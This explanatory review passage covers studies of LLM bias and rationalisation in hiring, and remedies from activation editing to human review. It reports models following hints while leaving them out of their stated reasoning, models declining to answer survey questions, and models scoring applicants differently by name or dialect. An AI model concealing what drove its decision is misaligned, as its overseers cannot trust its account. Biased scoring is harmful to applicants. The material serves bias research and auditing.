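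Researchers can use these categories to code emphasis in assessments of people. For example, Claude treated Tamika Williams's "format issues" as something to see past, which resembles trivialising costs. The categories don't measure bias by themselves, because Feng and colleagues applied them only to responses that followed the suggestion, and ordinary reasoning may be one-sided too. A hiring study would therefore still need counterfactual pairs.

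The suggestions barely changed how positive the reasoning sounded. Qwen's average sentiment score was 0.778 without a suggestion and 0.788 with one, on a scale from −1 to 2. Sentiment analysis of hiring assessments could also miss one-sided arguments, because a model can argue for either conclusion in the same tone.

### Models in experiments designed for people

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, took four studies of people's political opinions and repeated them with ten language models. People engage in *motivated reasoning* when they process information in a way that serves a goal, such as agreeing with their party. In one of the original studies, telling some participants that they would later have to justify their party affiliation made them agree more with their party's position on an energy law.

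The models didn't respond to such prompts as people had. Pate and colleagues compared the models' average opinions with people's across the experimental conditions, using a correlation that is 1 when both sets of results have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy study, but that model scored −0.26 in another. Models also declined to answer so often that only three of the ten gave enough opinions to analyse in all four studies.

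In two of the studies, people and models also rated the strength of the arguments on each side. People's ratings correlated closely with their support for the policy (0.79 and 0.90), and the correlation was weaker for every model. People who rationalise should rate the arguments for their preferred conclusion as stronger, so this is some evidence that models fit their reasons to their opinions less tightly than people do.

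Pate and colleagues' main prompts didn't assign the models a political party, so there was little party loyalty for a reminder to trigger. In one study, adding demographic details for some models didn't make their results match people's either, although the paper cites earlier work in which models with an assigned identity did show motivated reasoning. The experiment tests whether human prompts create a motive in a model. It is weaker evidence about whether a model will rationalise a leaning it already has.

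*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports a closer match between models and people. In a 2019 study, people relied on the fact that most pilots are men to estimate whether a man or a woman was the pilot. They then criticised "Person X" for saying that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. Vitali and Banaji ran this procedure 840 times on each of two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

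Both models also used gender in their own estimates and then condemned Person X. They were harsher than people, whose median ratings of the statement were 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o's median ratings were 2 and Claude's were 1, the lowest possible. Claude rated the statement's fairness 1 every time, so its answers also lacked the variety of human ones.

People were less critical when Person X made the same kind of claim about butchers or construction workers, but the models condemned those claims too. People often called Person X "sexist", while the models used drier words such as "outdated". When the researchers let the models divide imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to Person X and 15 cents to someone who thought the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave both recipients almost the same amount.

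It is doubtful that the models were being hypocritical. They almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, and this changes the right answer. Bayes' rule gives:

odds of being the doctor = starting odds × (share of doctors who operate / share of nurses who operate)

GPT-4o typically put the initial chance that the man was the doctor at 73%. Suppose that half of doctors and 5% of nurses operate. A man who has operated is then 96% likely to be the doctor, and a woman who has operated is 79% likely, so Person X is right that the man is more likely to be the doctor. If no nurses operate, both are certain to be doctors and Person X is wrong. The models' own figures therefore gave them good reason to call the statement inaccurate. People usually allowed that some nurses operate, so the charge of inconsistency applies more to them. The models weren't fully consistent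 either, since some of their estimates fell below 100%, and a factual mistake by Person X hardly explains why Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness.

### Does a model need a motive?

Norton and colleagues argued that people inflate a favourite's strengths partly to appear unbiased to themselves. A model has no obvious self-image to protect, so one could object that "motivated reasoning" implies a wish where there may only be a learned pattern of text. Training that rewards acceptable answers could teach a model to give respectable reasons without any such wish. Vitali and Banaji acknowledge a similar explanation for their own results, that the models simply recognised Person X's statement as a taboo kind of claim.

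The opposing view is that the pattern matters whatever its cause. Mirtaheri and Belkin define a response as motivated if the model changes its answer when given a hint and leaves the hint out of its reasoning. Their definition does not refer to desires. Vitali and Banaji likewise argue that it is a problem when a model's own judgment contradicts its criticism of others, regardless of the cause.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human self. People who write an essay against their own views often move towards the essay's position, especially if they believe they chose to write it. To see whether GPT-4o does the same, the researchers had it write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. They told it to ignore the essay, but its ratings after positive and negative essays still differed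 by 3.2 standard deviations when they had ordered it to write them, and by 4.2 when they had told it that it could choose freely.

Most of this effect has a simple explanation: the essay was still in the conversation and could influence the text that followed. Lehr and colleagues argue that this can't explain why choice increased the effect, and they found that differences in essay quality didn't explain it either. But people who choose to defend a view usually believe it, and a model could learn that from its training text. It could then continue the conversation as such a person would, without having anything like a self. Lehr and colleagues say it is unknown how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

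Researchers disagree partly because they use one term for different things. Pate and colleagues tested whether human goals changed models' opinions, while Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether models followed hints without saying so, so both results can be true. "Rationalisation" is a safer word for models because it requires only that something other than the stated reasons helped produce the choice. Describing models in terms of motives can also lead to untested predictions. For instance, threatening men's self-image made them less favourable to women in the replication by Tierney and colleagues, but that is no reason to expect the same of a model.

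Sincerity is even harder to compare between people and models. In two of the models that Mirtaheri and Belkin tested, a probe could identify the hinted option at the end of the reasoning with more than 86% accuracy, even though the text never mentioned it. The probe also succeeded when the model had rejected the hint, so its success shows only that the information was still available, not that the model was hiding the hint's influence. The jury experiments couldn't separate sincere reasons from pretexts either.

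Models have a practical advantage over people as subjects because a researcher can run them again on the same file. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Gemini scored each combination of freelancer and project three times, and the score varied in only 2.48% of cases, never by more than a point. If a model is that stable, a researcher who changes only the name on a file can have some confidence that any change in the score isn't due to chance, though switching to another name from the same group might also have changed the score.

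## What reduces the bias?

No remedy has worked in every test. The largest reduction in hiring bias came from editing models' internal activations, which an employer can't do with a commercial model. Employers can instead hide the applicant's group, fix the scoring rules, compare results under different names, ask the model for more reasoning or have a person review the decision. Some of these have helped, but part of the evidence comes from experiments on people or from tasks other than hiring.

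### Hiding the applicant's group

Deleting the name removed nearly all of the gender gap in the Japanese résumé test by Hoffstedde and colleagues, but most real files contain other clues to gender.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* measured how much those clues reveal, using Singapore résumés that had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Gemini 3 Flash could identify an applicant's ethnicity from languages alone, scoring about 0.97 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy. For gender, it scored only 0.47 from languages, but adding activities raised the score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so ordinary résumés would probably reveal less.

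The details also affected outcomes. When 18 models compared each résumé with a version that lacked these details, the highest and lowest group win rates differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average.

Employers could also delete languages from résumés, but models may still infer an applicant's background from other details. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) listed the same language, English, on all 620 résumés and varied only the sentences about community work, activities and interests. Nine open-weight models still identified the applicant's background 76% of the time. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were subtle.

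However, the models' scores for minority applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 from their scores for otherwise identical Anglo applicants. A model can evidently recognise someone's background without it affecting the score. But these applicants met every essential requirement, and most of the models shortlisted all of them, so the test gives little evidence about borderline cases.

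A college can also reveal an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges, and the race gaps in this test and a related one reached 7.6 points. Deleting the college would hide that clue but also remove a qualification that many employers want to see.

Writing style is harder to remove. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about short texts. In one experiment the texts contained names, and in another they appeared in either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English. These are the average differences in how often the models called the person hireable:

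| Cue | Difference in "hireable" answers |
|---|---|
| Arab rather than white name | +7.6 points |
| Black rather than white name | +3.1 points |
| African American Vernacular rather than Standard American English | −30.5 points |

All 19 models penalised the dialect. If an employer deleted the names, a Black applicant who writes in dialect would lose a small advantage but still face the large dialect penalty. The dialect figure comes from only 15 pairs of self-introductions, and few people write a résumé in dialect. The figure is more relevant to chat interviews and written answers, where applicants may use their everyday language.

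Interviews may have a similar problem. *Invisible Filters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored anonymised transcripts of Indian interviewees lower for hireability than those of British interviewees. The transcripts came from different people, though, so some of the difference may reflect what they said.

### Fixing the criteria first

*Constructed Criteria* found that committing to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender removed people's bias, but nobody appears to have tested this on a language model. It might help a little, since Gemini applied slightly different weights to different groups in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*.

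In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested a stricter version in which the model doesn't make the decision. Models extracted facts, such as a credit score and a debt ratio, from a file into a fixed form. An ordinary computer program then applied a written rule to the form. The program can't weigh the facts differently for different applicants, because its only input is the form.

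They tested this on short scenarios from ten areas, including hiring, lending and medicine. Each scenario had two versions that differed in a detail that shouldn't matter. The detail was a person's name or background, the prestige of a source or institution, or the wording of a fact, such as "95% survived" instead of "5% died". The table shows how often the decision changed between versions:

| Model | Model decides | Fixed rule decides |
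|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | No improvement |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

The rule reduced changes in decisions in seven of nine models. In hiring, no decision changed under the rule, whichever detail the researchers swapped. This is encouraging but weak evidence about race and gender, because swapping names and backgrounds changed only 2.2% of decisions even without the rule. Swapping prestige changed 5.8% and wording 5.0%, so most of the improvement must have come from those two.

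GPT-5.2 got worse, which Basu and Chakraborty attribute to inconsistent extraction. Education decisions also seem to have got worse. They almost never changed when the models decided freely, but under the rule 12% changed with prestige and 16% with wording, possibly because a strict cut-off can turn a small difference in extraction into a different verdict.

Biased interpretation can also enter during extraction. One of their example forms has a field for whether a company's finances are "strong", which is already a judgement. A form that asks for years of experience leaves less room for bias than one that asks whether the experience is "relevant". However, a rule that uses only countable facts will miss some good applicants, and it can still exclude one group more often if fewer people in that group meet its criteria.

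A less drastic option is to keep the model as the judge but have it score each criterion separately. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes this design as a remedy for models that favoured applicants who expressed trust in AI. The model scores skills, impact and professionalism, and records the applicant's attitude to AI in a separate field that doesn't count towards the total. An employer could do the same with hobbies or volunteering. The attitude may still influence the other scores, though, because the model reads the whole file.

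Scoring guides, or *rubrics*, can introduce errors. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that changing only the order of a rubric's options changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that locking a rubric makes judgements more consistent. This doesn't show that locking a rubric closes gaps between groups, because consistent judgements can still be unfair.

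More detailed instructions don't necessarily help. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that when models scored several traits, their scores generally matched those of human markers better with a few keywords in the prompt than with detailed guidelines. The study measured agreement with human markers, who may also be biased.

### Running each file under another name

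Researchers measure bias with counterfactual pairs, and the same method can be used to check real decisions. For example, an employer can run each applicant's file through the model twice, once with the original name and once with a name from another group. If the decision changes, it is unstable, and the employer can review the file more closely.

The employer could also average the two scores:

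adjusted score = (score with name A + score with name B) / 2

If a model gives a résumé 6 out of 10 under a man's name and 7 under a woman's, averaging the scores gives 6.5 whichever name the applicant really has. Apart from random variation, the name then gives no one an advantage. This method requires scoring each résumé twice, and it doesn't correct for clues to gender that stay in both versions, such as a mention of a women's football team.

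Some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the group. Basu and Chakraborty estimated how often this happens by testing 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, such as "significant" for "substantial". About 5% of those decisions changed, a higher rate than when they swapped names and backgrounds. But they tested each model on only about 100 such swaps, so they could easily have missed gaps of 3 to 5 points.

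*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models prioritise emergency patients, separates the possible causes more carefully. Its main test changes a patient's gender and first name together. A second changes only the gender, making Keisha a man with the same name. A third replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another Black woman's name. If the third test changes as many decisions as the first, the model is probably reacting to any change of name, so the first result is poor evidence of gender bias.

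The answers a model is allowed to give also matter. When Chen and Xiao made models choose one of two résumés, minority applicants appeared to win only 39% as often as Anglo ones. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the comparisons a tie. Chen and Xiao conclude that the forced choice had created a false gap, partly because models tended to pick whichever résumé came first. They are probably right about most of the gap, but a tie can also hide a weak preference that would matter if an employer had only one vacancy.

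An employer should test the exact model, prompt and job description it plans to use, even if the model shows no bias on average. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports no overall effect of names on scores, but possible differences for particular combinations of model and job.

Comparing scores alone would miss some selective emphasis, so the employer should also list the faults the model names for each version and check whether any appear in only one. When Claude judged the same résumé under the names Todd Baker and Tamika Williams, it counted the missing location as a concern only for Baker. This check would have revealed the difference, and the employer could then apply the concern to both versions or drop it.

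Basu and Chakraborty came close to this kind of comparison. For 140 pairs in which the decision changed, they used software to test whether each version's explanation implied the other's. In 80% of the pairs it didn't, and they call these changes "reasoned". That label seems too generous, because a model that selectively emphasised one applicant's faults would also give different explanations. They didn't count the faults, so it is unclear how often this happened.

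### Asking for longer reasoning

Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice a stereotype before it answers. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with the word-labelling task that Bai and colleagues designed. They used 15 stereotypes and ran each one 50 times per model, with and without reasoning. The scores use the same scale, on which 0 means no bias:

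| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, then o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude's result is the clearest because the researchers could turn reasoning on and off in the same model. They compared two different OpenAI models, so other differences between those models may have contributed. Llama had no built-in reasoning mode, so they asked it to think step by step.

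Reasoning reduced bias most for the stereotype linking Black people with guilt, and hardly at all for the one about skin tone. Apsel and Jones suggest that the model may not connect words such as "dark" and "light" with race because they have other common meanings. Sun and colleagues found something similar with "black".

They also tried words that have nothing to do with social groups. For example, "cause" is neutral in itself but often appears next to words for bad things, while "restore" often appears next to words for good ones. Reasoning didn't weaken these associations in any of the models, so it doesn't seem to suppress associations in general. More likely, some models use their reasoning to apply what developers taught them about prejudice.

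If so, reasoning may help less with hiring decisions, where nothing in the prompt looks like a stereotype. When models had to explain their decisions in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, the average gap between the best- and worst-placed groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons. But those explanations were two or three sentences long, much shorter than o3's and Claude's reasoning. A better test would have models reason at length about the same résumés.

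### Editing the model's activations

*Affine concept editing* changes the numbers that represent race inside a model, rather than instructing the model to disregard race. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every piece of text into an *activation*, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. If texts about Black and white applicants tend to produce points in different places, a direction runs from one group of points to the other. Karvonen and Marks moved every point to the middle along that direction.

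They did this separately at each layer, in four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people from the two groups and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its usual amount of variation, so that a few very large numbers don't dominate, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction, u.
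3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move each activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint.

In symbols, the last two steps are:

b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

The dot is a *dot product*, which measures how far a point lies along the direction u. The part in brackets is the activation's distance from the midpoint along u, and subtracting it moves the activation to the midpoint in that direction.

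Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let u be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the groups' averages lie at 6 and 2 along it, so b is 4. One applicant's activation is (5, 5), which lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. This is 3 above b, so the edit subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (3.2, 2.6). Another applicant's activation is (1.4, 0.2), which lies at 1, so the edit adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and also gives (3.2, 2.6). The original activations differed only along u, and the later parts of the model can't distinguish the edited ones.

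The researchers found and subtracted one direction for race and another for gender. They moved activations to the midpoint because the simpler method of setting them to zero had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The researchers tested the edit on four open-weight models, using the prompts in which anti-bias instructions had failed. It reduced gaps of up to about 11 points to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the college was the only hint of race in a résumé, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. This suggests the models had been reacting to race in those résumés and not just to the colleges' prestige.

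The cost in general ability varied. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Editing the models changed the share of applicants they accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points in settings where they had shown no bias. The edited models may still have accepted different people, so an employer would need to check that they pick well-qualified applicants.

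The method also has practical limits. It requires access to the activations, so only the developer could apply it to a model such as Claude or GPT. The researchers tested it only for race (Black and white applicants) and gender (men and women), so using it for age or disability would require finding new directions. It may also transfer less well than their results suggest. They cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who used a related method on two smaller models. That method removed only about half the bias and worked poorly on differently worded prompts.

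### Should a model notice race or ignore it?

The success of this edit is compatible with *Aligned but Blind*, in which making a model more aware of race reduced its stereotypes, because the two remedies address different problems. In the word test, the model took "black" for a colour and didn't apply what it had learned about racial prejudice. In the hiring tests, the model seems to have detected the applicant's race and favoured Black applicants because of it. More awareness of race could reduce the bias in the word test but increase it in the hiring tests.

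Awareness doesn't always help with stereotypes either. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. It used 2,019 tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and a version of each in Standard American English with the same meaning. The models rated the AAVE tweets more negatively, and the difference grew when the prompt named the dialect. It also grew when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking applicants.

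Naming a group seems to activate whatever the model has learned about it, which may be a warning against prejudice, a tendency to favour the group or a stereotype. It is hard to predict which of these will most affect the model's decision. Researchers could learn more by testing both remedies on the same model and the same hiring decisions.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias without adding or removing information about groups. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further to give a tweet in dialect the same ratings it had given the standard version. This reduced the bias on several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated one tweet at a time. The improvement was less consistent when it compared two tweets, so an employer couldn't assume that training on individual scores would also make rankings fair.

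### Having a person review the decision

Many employers rely on people to review AI hiring decisions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies let AI reject applicants without human review. The study tested how well such reviewers resist a biased recommendation.

The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, each made four hiring decisions. For each decision, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision in which a participant chose him.

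Participants made the first decision alone. In the other three they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had set how biased these were. Because participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, they had to favour one side. The table shows how often they chose two white candidates and one other:

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
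|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Favour white candidates about 75% of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Favour white candidates about 25% of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly, whichever group the recommendations favoured. They resisted extremely biased ones slightly, but still followed them 85% to 91% of the time.

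The design probably exaggerates how easily people follow the AI. The qualified candidates were nearly equal, so following the AI didn't lead to a worse hire and was a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment doesn't show that people would accept a weak candidate over a strong one. But many real applicants are closely matched too, and a small bias matters most in those cases.

A low opinion of the AI did not consistently protect participants from its bias. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones. Those who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when extreme bias matched racial stereotypes, but changed them by 49 percentage points on average when it went against stereotypes. These are exploratory results from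 small subgroups, and participants gave their opinions of the AI afterwards.

Participants who took an Implicit Association Test on race and status before choosing were about 13 points more likely to pick candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs. Wilson and colleagues see this as a sign that bias training could help. The evidence is weak, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test also shifted choices between high- and low-status jobs in general, which isn't the same as making people less likely to follow the AI.

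The recommendations in this experiment came without written reasons. Reasons might help a reviewer spot a bad decision, and Wilson and colleagues cite research in which some kinds of explanation made people rely less on AI. But a list of true faults is especially hard to challenge, because checking it against the résumé won't show whether the model overlooked or excused the same faults in another candidate.

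Experience with many files wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Suppose that a model names 0.3 more faults on average for men, and that the number of faults varies between applicants with a standard deviation of 2. A reviewer who reads assessments of 25 men and 25 women is comparing two averages whose difference has this standard error:

2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57

The bias is about half as large as the random variation, so even a reviewer who counted every fault would probably miss it. Reviewers have a better chance of noticing it if they compare assessments of the same applicant under different names, because a fault that appears in only one version is easy to see. Reviewers could also make their own choice before seeing the recommendation, although Wilson and colleagues did not test whether people would keep that choice after seeing it.
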